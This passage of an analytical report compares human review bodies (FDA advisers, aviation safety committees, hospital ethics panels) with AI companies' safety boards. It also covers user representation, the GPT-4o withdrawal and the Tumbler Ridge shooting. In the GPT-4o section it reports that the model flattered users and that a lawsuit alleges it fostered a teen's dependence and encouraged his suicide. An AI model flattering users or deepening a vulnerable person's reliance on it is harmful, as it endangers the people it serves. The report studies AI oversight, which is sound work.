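The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. A committee mostly discharges people whose own doctors want to keep them, so the patients it discharges were probably more ill to begin with. A fairer test would compare patients whom a committee narrowly decided to release with those it narrowly decided to keep. Readmission is also a poor measure of error, because a patient who spends eight good months at home and then returns may have been right to want to leave.

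These figures do not show how the panels weighed the doctors' evidence. Researchers could test this with matched case files, as suggested for hospital ethics committees. They could also compare cases with and without a report from an outside psychiatrist, though patients who can obtain such a report may have stronger cases.

### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug, but it does not have to follow their advice. Some committee members represent patients, consumers or industry. The law requires the committee's meetings to be public, with rare exceptions.

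Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They compared each committee's majority vote, taken from the minutes, with what the FDA did afterwards. Overall, 88% of the FDA's actions matched the votes. For new drugs, the results depended on when they checked.

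| Vote on a new drug | FDA's action matched after one year | FDA's action matched by November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

A year after the votes, the FDA had followed positive and negative ones about equally often. It later approved more drugs from both groups, so its decisions came to agree more often with positive votes and less often with negative ones. By November 2022 it had approved 20 drugs that the advisers had voted against, at least 12 of them more than a year after the vote. A late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA had rejected the advice, because the company may have produced better evidence after the vote.

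The advisers rarely had a chance to consider that evidence, because the FDA asked for a repeat vote on only eight drugs. They recommended delaying decisions on two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before then.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the study to mean that the FDA avoids reconvening advisers to protect its reputation. The voting record shows only that the FDA rarely reconvened them, which could also be because meetings take a great deal of time and effort.

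Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high overall match. The advisers may persuade the FDA, or they may correctly predict what it would have done anyway. The FDA may also organise meetings in ways that favour the decision it wants. If FDA staff recorded their own view before each meeting, researchers could see how often a vote changed that view.

The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. An agency with that choice could follow all the advice it received and still make most of its decisions without any. The FDA's committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

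A yes-or-no vote is also a crude measure of advice, because a yes with serious reservations counts the same as an enthusiastic one. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* looked at how often cancer drug advisers said they struggled to choose between yes and no. The FDA worded its questions differently from one meeting to the next, which may have affected the answers.

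### Aviation event review committees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wants airline staff to report their own mistakes. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low, and nobody else notices. If the airline takes part in the Aviation Safety Action Program, the pilot can report the error to an event review committee made up of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector.

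The committee decides whether to accept the report and then investigates. Members may call the pilot, get air traffic control recordings or re-create the flight in a simulator, according to American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. They can require the pilot to take more training and recommend changes to the airline. The guide is based on committees that the FAA considered high-performing, so others may be less thorough.

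The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires review committee members to reach consensus. Each must find a decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. If they cannot agree on a possible violation of the rules, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report, which gives the union and the airline a good reason to compromise.

The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the airline may not use the report as grounds for discipline. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol offences, deliberate falsification, or reckless or intentional violations. A pilot who refuses the required training can also lose this protection. The airline may still discipline someone based on evidence it obtained independently, such as a complaint from another crew member.

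In 1999 researchers from Sandia National Laboratories watched one of these committees at American Airlines. *Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (Ganter, Dean and Cloer, 2000) describes a union representative defending pilots against unfair blame and an FAA representative insisting that a rule was clear when the others found it ambiguous. The committee had to agree on every report for the programme to continue. After each decision, the members tore the report from their binders and put it on a pile for shredding.

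Ganter and colleagues thought the consensus rule kept any one party from dominating. That is plausible, because each member answered to a different organisation and could withhold agreement. But the researchers observed only one committee and did not compare consensus with other ways of deciding. The FAA also paid for the study.

A committee can also have three separate seats held by people who are not very independent of one another. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died in an accident while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident to the programme within 24 hours, and the committee accepted their report.

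A complaint from an FAA inspector outside the committee led to an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). The auditors found that the FAA's member on the committee had flown for the same airline. The airline and the union received the pilots' report immediately, but this member first saw it at the meeting, seven days after the accident. The member later gave the airline and the union a confidential document from the inspector who had complained.

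The committee may have been right to accept the report. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicise a ban on running engines at high power near the terminal among the contributing factors. But the regulator's representative had a tie to one of the other two parties and less time with the evidence than either of them, and so would have found it hard to challenge their account.

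### Protection for people who report

American Airlines' programme handled about 17,000 reports between 1994 and 1999. Participants told Ganter and colleagues that less than 1% of the events would have become known without it. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary reporting would be lost if people risked prosecution and penalties. These are supporters' estimates, and nobody counted the mistakes that went unreported. But many errors are known only to the person who made them, so the share that would stay hidden without voluntary reporting could well be high.

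Pilots could easily lose this protection. *Rebuilding ASAP* (Linda Werfelman, AeroSafety World, 2009) describes how pilots' programmes lapsed at Delta, American, Comair and US Airways after disputes over how the airlines treated pilots who had reported mistakes. Delta's was out of action for more than two years. At the time, each programme expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it.

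According to the pilots' union, many pilots regarded even an extra test or simulator session as punishment, so the airlines may not have been mistreating anyone. Yet a committee that cannot require training can do little about a pilot's mistakes. In the FAA's surveys, half of the respondents in 2005 and a quarter in 2007 said people saw the programme as an amnesty. The surveys were small, with only 12 participants in 2006, so the drop may mean little.

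Courts can also weaken the protection. After a Comair jet crashed in 2006, killing 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's safety reports. The judge ruled that Congress could have made such reports confidential but never had. An airline and its regulator may therefore be unable to keep a report out of a lawsuit, even if they keep their promise not to punish the person who filed it.

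The FAA has since stopped the programmes from expiring every two years, though any party can still withdraw at any time. Under a 2018 law, a voluntary report is presumed to qualify for the programme unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes a more recent order that generally exempts information shared through a government and industry safety partnership from public records requests.

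### Whether corrections last

Finding the cause of a mistake is of limited use if nobody fixes it. In one quarter, an airline submitted 310 reports under the aviation programme but listed only three safety improvements. Some gap is to be expected, because many reports may describe the same problem and some need no new measure. Recurring problems are more troubling. At one airline, missed checklist items were among the most serious events in the first quarter of 2006. Retraining was supposed to emphasise them, but the problem continued in the next two quarterly reports.

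Airlines may reject a committee's recommendations for wider changes, but under the FAA's guidance the programme's manager must record any recommendation that the airline does not carry out, and why. The committee can check this record later. The FAA also tells committees to review each year whether earlier corrections worked and whether later changes have undone them.

In a related FAA programme, airlines disclose their own violations. An audit summarised in *Audit Reports* found that the FAA did not make sure that airlines fully carried out their corrections, verify that these solved the problem, or require airlines to identify a violation's root cause.

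Hospitals often look for such causes through root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why something went wrong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, a 2025 study, sorts the recommendations from these investigations by strength. Training counts as weak because it depends on people remembering to behave differently. Reviewing how staff hold safety meetings counts as medium. A strong recommendation changes the system itself, such as by altering an electronic form so that only senior doctors can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call.

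By that standard, reminding engineers to test two bookkeeping agents together would be a weak response to the clinic's leak. Software that blocked uploads to public websites would be a strong one, because it wouldn't depend on anyone remembering the incident.

*Our first review*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, found that most of the recommendations investigators made after incidents were weak. After one patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, investigators blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. They did not explain what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

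Strength is a prediction about what will work, so results still need to be checked. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident* reviewed 11 studies of hospital investigations. In one, local managers rated the effects of 277 completed actions, scoring 84% as "better" or "much better" and none as "worse". However, managers may rate changes in their own departments generously, and no study in the review had comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. One study reported that similar incidents had recurred despite several investigations.

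### The evidence for each design feature

Four features might help reviewers change outcomes: evidence from a separate source, members appointed by outsiders, a duty to give reasons, and protection for people who report problems. The table separates what researchers measured from what is only plausible.

| Feature | Measured | Plausible but not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | No effect measured in these studies | Reviewers who gather their own evidence notice what a report leaves out |
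| Outside appointment | Outside committees rated the same animal protocols lower than home committees did | Members whom outsiders choose are more willing to object |
| Duty to give reasons | No effect measured in these studies | Decision-makers find it harder to ignore advice if they must explain why |
| Protected reporting | One airline's programme handled about 17,000 reports | Most of those events would otherwise have stayed hidden |

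In six of the eight cases where an FDA advisory committee voted twice on the same drug, it opposed the drug the first time and supported it the second. The advisers may have changed their minds because the companies returned with better data. But a company with worse data would be unlikely to ask for another hearing, so these cases cannot show how readily advisers respond to unfavorable evidence.

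The result on animal protocols is the closest thing here to a measured effect, but it concerns the reviewers' distance from the applicant more than who appointed them. The outside reviewers came from other institutions' committees, and many were presumably animal researchers themselves. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* reports that in Sweden, by contrast, local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose the lay members, and that lay members and animal welfare experts must make up half of each committee. A direct test of appointment would be to send the same protocols to Swedish and American committees and have both apply the same rules.

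The evidence on the duty to give reasons comes only from individual cases. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted nearly unanimously against it. The public could see that the agency had overruled them, and the decision damaged its reputation. That may make officials more careful next time, but also less eager to ask for a vote.

The effect of protected reporting would be the easiest to measure, because the lapses at the four airlines created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how many hazards each airline learned about before, during and after its lapse, using airlines whose programmes continued as a control. But they would need the airlines' records, which confidentiality rules kept even the government's auditors from seeing.

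## Whether affected users are represented

The clinic's leaked spreadsheet named four hundred patients, few of whom had probably heard of the bookkeeping agent. Suppose the AI company announces that its incident review "represented" them. It could mean any of four things:

- Likeness: a board member resembles the patients, perhaps because a hospital once leaked her own records.
- Advocacy: somebody has a duty to argue for the patients, as a lawyer does for a client.
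- Consultation: the company asked some patients what they thought before it decided.
- Recourse: the patients can bring a complaint or an appeal, and somebody has to answer it.

A group can have one of these without the others. The board member whose records leaked may still want uploads restored by Friday, and an advocate who has nothing in common with the patients may serve them very well. Patients who answer a survey may never learn whether anyone read it, and recourse doesn't help patients who don't know about the leak.

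Attending a meeting does not by itself give affected people a say in it. *Exploration of Clinical Ethics Consultation in Uganda* (Nanyonga, Kutyabami and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with breast cancer who attended the meeting at which specialists discussed her case. She said they had her undress in front of the group and she felt unable to object. Many patients at the same hospital did not know where to take a concern, and one said that others kept quiet for fear of losing their treatment. The researchers sought out people who had faced difficult issues in their care, so these accounts do not show how common such experiences are.

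### The companies' bodies

The table lists any known representation of users and third parties in the main bodies. "None known" means there is no public evidence of representation, though a company may do something in private.

| Body | Likeness | Advocacy | Consultation | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | None known, as members are company leaders | None known | None known, though it may ask outside experts | None known |
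| OpenAI's SSC | None known | A duty to the company's mission, but to no particular group | None known | None known |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Members study or treat people like those affected | None known | OpenAI consults the members | None known |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | None known, as they are technical organisations | None known | None known | None known |
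| Anthropic's trust, safety committee and scaling officer | None known | None known for a particular group | None known | None known |
| Google DeepMind's governance councils | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Bylaws require geographic diversity | None known | The public can suggest members | Users can appeal decisions about posts |

If board members only need to resemble users loosely to represent them, every board qualifies, because its members presumably use chatbots themselves. Two of OpenAI's directors also run companies that are its customers, though the head of a bank poorly represents a lonely teenager. The SSC comes closer to advocating for users, since its members must put the mission before shareholders. But their duty is to humanity as a whole, so they decide whose interests take priority when people's interests conflict.

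No known rule lets a customer who complains to OpenAI insist that the SAG or the SSC hear the case.

Schuett and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, many of whom belong to historically marginalised communities. They wanted ethics boards to represent those communities adequately, partly because members with different backgrounds are more likely to spot unfamiliar risks. This reason is about improving risk assessment, so it applies even if nobody has a right to a seat on the board.

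### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI created the council in October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT and its video app, Sora, affect people's emotions and mental health. The council began with eight members, from institutions including Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. A version of OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), lists six, none of them from either university. Most of the six are researchers in psychology, children's development or computing. Another, Robert Ross, began as a paediatrician and later ran a large health foundation.

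OpenAI describes all the members by their professional expertise, though some may also have had a mental health crisis or a child who confided in a chatbot. They advise, ask questions and help define what healthy use looks like, but the company makes the decisions. Individual members had already advised it on parental controls, including which to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress.

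The council's best-known disagreement with OpenAI was over an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The members unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get past the age checks.

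OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's age detection had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have accessed the erotica.

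The outcome matched the council's advice, but the council may have had little influence on it. Criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive (heise online, *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*). Investors can withhold money and employees can withhold labour, whereas the council could only give advice. The council may have helped persuade them, though no public evidence shows whether it did.

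Mathematicians, another affected group, got attention quickly. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a model that went on to resolve more than 100 open problems in mathematics. By September 21, the company had announced the *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an independent group to guide how it reviews and communicates such results. Mathematicians are few and well organised, and some of them work at OpenAI. People who turn to a chatbot in distress have none of these advantages, and mostly experts speak for them. More than 80 licensed mental health professionals helped build OpenAI's test of how models handle such conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which describes the test, also includes some work on users' own perspectives.

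### Asking the public

AI companies have also consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The same year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together about 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its models' behaviour and compared their answers with its own guidelines.

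None of these exercises let users vote on whether to launch a model or how to respond to an incident, and there is no public evidence that any leading developer has done so. Anthropic's participants voted only on general principles, and the company decided what to do with the results.

There are practical reasons for this. A company has time to survey the public about a principle, and people can judge it without seeing secret evidence, whereas an incident may require a decision the same day. But many incident decisions apply a threshold set in advance, such as how dangerous a user must seem before the company calls the police. A company could ask the public about that threshold without revealing anything about any user.

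### The argument for a seat

People who want users or third parties on review boards usually rely on three premises:

1. People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in decisions about it.
2. Experts do not reliably know those people's interests, or do not give them enough weight.
3. A seat on the board would change what the board decides.

If one of these fails, the case for a seat is much weaker, though there may still be a good case for consultation or a right to complain.

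### Who has a claim to a say

People routinely impose risks on one another without holding a vote, though it seems unfair when a company profits from a launch while strangers bear the danger. Anyone who drives through a town puts its pedestrians at some risk, and the pedestrians rely on traffic law, insurance and the courts for protection. They have a claim to reasonable care and to compensation, but that doesn't give them a say in planning the journey.

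People have a stronger claim to a say in a review board's decisions when the possible harm to them is grave, they cannot avoid it, and no other institution protects them well. By that standard, third parties have a better claim than users. A ChatGPT user can close the app, but the clinic's patients could not opt out of an agent they had never heard of.

The premise also covers more people than its supporters may intend. If people endangered by a release should have a vote on it, so should people who would be hurt by a delay, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model might help find.

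Some people who bear a risk do not want to decide. Førde and Linja (2015), in *It scares me to know that we might not have been there!*, interviewed relatives of seriously ill children in Norway after hospital ethics committees had discussed whether to limit the children's treatment. All of them had wanted to attend, but all except one couple did not want responsibility for the decision. Some worried that they had influenced the discussion too much. Choosing whether a child's treatment continues is a far heavier burden than voting on a software release, so users may not share the relatives' reluctance. Still, the finding is a reason to ask affected people what kind of say they want before designing it.

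### What experts miss

The same interviews are the best evidence here that professionals can misjudge the people they are trying to help. Every Norwegian hospital trust has an ethics committee, and most committees include a patient representative, but only a few routinely invite patients or relatives to discuss their own cases. Førde and Linja studied two of the most experienced of those few and interviewed nine parents and a grandfather of patients in six cases.

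The relatives thought the doctors' descriptions of the children were incomplete. One parent thought the doctors made the child sound less aware than the child was. The family spent at least 23 hours a day with the child, the parent said, while a doctor would come in for three minutes, look for a particular response, and conclude there was none. Another couple complained that the doctors had understated how much their child was suffering. So the families were not simply asking for more treatment.

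These are the relatives' own judgements, and nobody checked them against an independent account of the children. The doctors referred every case and made the first approach to the families. None of the families was in open conflict with the hospital over the decision. Førde and Linja describe the relatives as well informed and articulate, and caution that others might find it harder. They also cite an American study of 20 ethics consultations in the early 1990s in which patients and relatives were less satisfied than doctors and nurses.

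Experts sometimes notice what affected people have at stake. OpenAI's council, for example, raised the danger to children without having any children on it. The harder problem may be how much weight these interests get once someone raises them, which depends on who makes the final decision.

### Whether a seat changes decisions

American committees that review research on human subjects must have at least one member with no other tie to the institution. Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied such committees at leading medical centres and found that these community members participated less than other members in reviewing individual studies and were seldom the designated reviewer. Members who rarely present a study have less chance to shape how the others see it. They may still have influenced some decisions, since a single good question can alter a consent form, but the findings suggest that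 a seat does not bring equal influence.

In the United Kingdom, patients have had little formal part in clinical ethics committees. *Hospital/clinical ethics committees' notion* (Hajibabaee, Joolaee and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the first, founded in London in 1995, which works closely with the hospital trust's medical director and advises on problems that clinical colleagues bring to it. In a 2020 case about a gravely ill child at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a High Court judge criticised the lack of family involvement in the ethics committee's discussion and the lack of guidance on involving families.

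A case from a Norwegian nursing home shows what a relative can contribute. *Clinical ethics committees in nursing homes* (Magelssen and Karlsen, 2021) describes an old man with dementia who liked to walk into town alone, across several busy roads. Staff fetched him after about two hours. Four members of the local ethics committee met the ward manager, three of her staff and the man's son for 75 minutes. The son explained that his father had always been active and would have accepted the danger. The committee advised the home to let him keep walking alone, and the limit rose to three hours.

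The committee said the son's evidence helped, but it may not have changed the decision much. The manager already leaned towards letting the man walk, and she mainly gained support for a choice she found hard to bear alone. Magelssen and Karlsen chose the case because it had gone well, but neither the man himself nor anyone representing the other residents attended. Those residents got less attention whenever staff went out to look for him.

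The value of a users' representative's vote can be calculated separately from the value of her evidence. Under majority rule, the invented board of five stopped 84% of dangerous releases. If one member is replaced by a users' representative who objects to every dangerous release but persuades nobody, the board stops 92% of them, because only two of the other four members need to object. If she objects to every safe release too, the share of safe releases stopped rises from 6% to 18%.

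Suppose instead that the board keeps its five members and hears from a user who has no vote. If that testimony raises each member's probability of objecting to a dangerous release from 0.7 to 0.8, the board stops 94% of dangerous releases. The size of that increase is an assumption, and the testimony would have no effect if members ignored it. But affected people might gain more from a right to give evidence than from one vote in five, and the relatives in Norway seem to have wanted something like that right.

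### Size, secrets and token members

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and no single board member could speak for all of them because they disagree about privacy, politics, and how much a chatbot should sound like a friend. A company that appoints one user to its board can also choose someone who agrees with it.

This is a serious objection to representation by likeness, but a weaker one to representation by advocacy. A public defender can represent clients who have little in common, because the job is to find out what each of them needs. An advocate on a review board could be required to identify every group a decision would affect, report where the groups' interests conflict, and record the objections of those the board decided against. Giving affected users several seats would also help, and a board of ten or more has room for them.

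Confidentiality also makes representation difficult. A representative who sees trade secrets or instructions for a weapon cannot discuss them with the people she represents, and she may gradually adopt the outlook of the colleagues she can discuss them with. But companies already share sensitive material with outside assessors under agreed terms. An advocate for the clinic's patients would need to know how long the file was public and who downloaded it, and neither fact would help a competitor. The objection is strongest for reviews of biological or cyber weapons, where the evidence is dangerous.

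The seat may also be only for show. One layperson among specialists may say little, and the company can still point to her when critics complain. A New Zealand inquiry in 1988 recommended independent ethics committees with laypeople in half the seats and a lay chair, according to Hajibabaee and colleagues. A Croatian law of 1997 requires five-member committees in health care institutions to have two members from outside medicine. Such quotas keep lay members from being isolated, but don't give them expertise or time. One lay member who has a budget for her own analyst and regularly presents cases would probably have more influence than two who have neither.

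### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's warmth, and some thought of it as a friend or relied on it for support. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In late January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and it did so on February 13.

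Other people had reason to want GPT-4o withdrawn. OpenAI had already had to roll it back because it flattered users. Less than three weeks after the first withdrawal, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence in their son and encouraged his suicide. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. His death after months of conversations with GPT-4o does not by itself show what the model caused.

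If OpenAI had reserved a seat for a user when it reviewed withdrawing GPT-4o, the seat could have gone to someone who talked to the model every evening and was about to lose what felt like a companion, or to a parent like Adam's. Both would have had a real interest to describe, but whichever one got the seat would not have represented the other.

Random selection would not have solved this. If 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, a random panel of 20 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them, and a panel of 1,000 would have had a 63% chance. Yet on a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. The users the model had harmed may have been an even smaller group.

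The August 2025 protest worked as a quick, informal appeal. But it favoured people who were well enough to post and could threaten to cancel a subscription, whereas Adam's parents had to go to court. A company that measures users' interests by complaints and cancellations will hear nothing from users who have died, and much less from those the product has isolated than from those who love it.

An advocate with a duty to both groups might have looked for terms both could accept, and OpenAI would not have had to let either group decide. Users who depend on a model can reasonably ask for notice, a way to save their conversations and help with the change. OpenAI gave them no notice the first time and about two weeks the second. The families of vulnerable users can reasonably ask the company not to keep a dangerous model running simply because some customers are fond of it.

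### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She was a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and her victims were third parties to that product.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for the "furtherance of violent activities" eight months before the shooting. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

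Over several days in June 2025, the Canadian school shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it, The Standard reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had considered a referral but concluded that the activity did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

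It is still disputed which leaders made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that the investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint also alleges "on information and belief" that Sam Altman ratified the decision, meaning that the plaintiffs believe this but cannot yet prove it.

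Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said in the statement, quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), that the investigators and the legal department report to him, but he did not say who made the final decision. The best-supported conclusion is that employees gave warnings and people above them chose not to pass them on.

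As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the residents of Tumbler Ridge had none of the four kinds of representation in that discussion. They could not seek recourse because they did not know they were in danger. Nobody could have consulted them without alarming a whole town over one account. Any likeness between them and the people in the discussion would have been luck. Only advocacy could have worked in June 2025, through someone whose job was to argue for the people a threat might endanger. The employees who wanted to call the police took on that role, apparently without any power to take the case further.

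A seat for users might even have made matters worse. Users have good reason to dislike a chatbot that reports them to the police, since most people who write about violence are novelists, gamers or angry teenagers who will never hurt anyone. OpenAI similarly argued that it alerts the authorities only about imminent risks because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. A users' representative could therefore have voted against the referral in good conscience. A board that weighs users' privacy against strangers' lives needs representatives for both groups.

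OpenAI also chose the threshold itself. Its privacy policy already allowed but did not require it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Within weeks of the shooting, the company said it would have referred the case to the police under changes it had since made, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). A company that can revise such a rule that quickly after a massacre could have asked outsiders about it beforehand. Altman later apologised to the town.

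Recourse came afterwards and was slow. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to let officials see the shooter's conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province sued in September. OpenAI is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

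In November OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them on December 3. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs.

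The judge did allow narrow redactions, including advice on making explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs had asked for these, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), so the people with the strongest interest in seeing the evidence were evidently able to judge which parts should stay secret.

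## Whether AI company boards defer to the teams they review

OpenAI publishes neither the SAG's recommendations nor the SSC's minutes. The worry that these boards defer therefore rests largely on an argument from hospitals, laboratories and other places where researchers have been able to study reviewers:

1. Review bodies that share a profession, an employer and a source of evidence with the people they review tend to defer to them.
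2. AI companies' review boards share all three.
3. Nothing in the boards' design offsets this.
4. So the boards probably defer.

The argument is much stronger for the SAG than for the SSC.

### Profession, employer and evidence

Most of the studies behind the first premise, including the Texas survey with its 70% agreement rate, measured agreement rather than deference. The study of animal research committees is more helpful because outside committees rated protocols lower than the applicants' own committees did. Many of the outside reviewers were presumably animal researchers too, so sharing a profession with the applicants did not stop them from being critical. Working for the same institution or knowing the applicant may matter more.

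Sharing a profession with the teams they review could even make reviewers less deferential. A machine learning researcher who reads that a model passed a security test can ask how hard the test was, while the head of a bank might have to trust the tester.

The SAG fits the second premise closely, because its members lead different parts of OpenAI and rely on reports that staff write. The mix of departments may help a little, since someone who doesn't work in research might ask a question that the people who trained the model would not.

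The SSC has less in common with the teams it reviews. Its members do not work for the company, and probably only two of the five are machine learning researchers. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that its chair can see the information the company's board receives about safety decisions. Most of that information presumably still comes from management, so the main thing the SSC shares with the teams is their evidence. The same seems true of Anthropic's safety and risk committee.

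### What might offset deference

The third premise is false for the SSC. The committee can require the company to halt a release, its members must put the mission before profit, and its chair has no seat on the company's board. Its newest member, Christiano, wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment". A specialist like him who can question a test result is a good safeguard against the committee deferring to the teams it reviews. But he is only one part-time director, and he joined after the attack on Hugging Face.

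The SAG has fewer protections. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, but its responsibilities come mainly from the Preparedness Framework, which management can change. Not For Private Gain points out that the later Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI must follow under California law, does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards.

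Fixed rules can also reduce deference, because a board that must stop any model scoring above a set threshold has less room to rely on the team's judgement. But companies can change their rules. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them, then weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

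OpenAI's embedded assessors could give its boards a separate source of evidence, but staff cannot speak to them freely. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. So if an unapproved engineer wanted to tell the assessors that a manager had misled the SAG, OpenAI would hear about the contact before they could discuss it. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

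### What the Safety and Security Committee has delayed

The best evidence that a board resists the teams it reviews comes from Kolter. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, under oath in Musk v. Altman, he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

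The requests for data are the more informative part of this testimony, because a board that delays a launch to see more data is at least trying to test the team's reasons. That holds even if the SSC eventually approved every model.

The testimony leaves out which models the SSC delayed, why, and for how long. Two weekend-long delays would mean much less than two three-month delays. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may respect the committee or the committee may ask only for delays that managers will accept. Kolter had some reason to present the SSC as active, since the case concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but he was describing specific events under oath.

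Much less is public about the models the SSC let through. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which the company had just released. OpenAI has released many other models since, so the SSC has presumably cleared, or at least not stopped, far more than it has delayed. For example, if the SSC had reviewed 20 releases by the time Kolter testified, two formal delays would give an agreement rate of 90%.

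### Pauses that management chose

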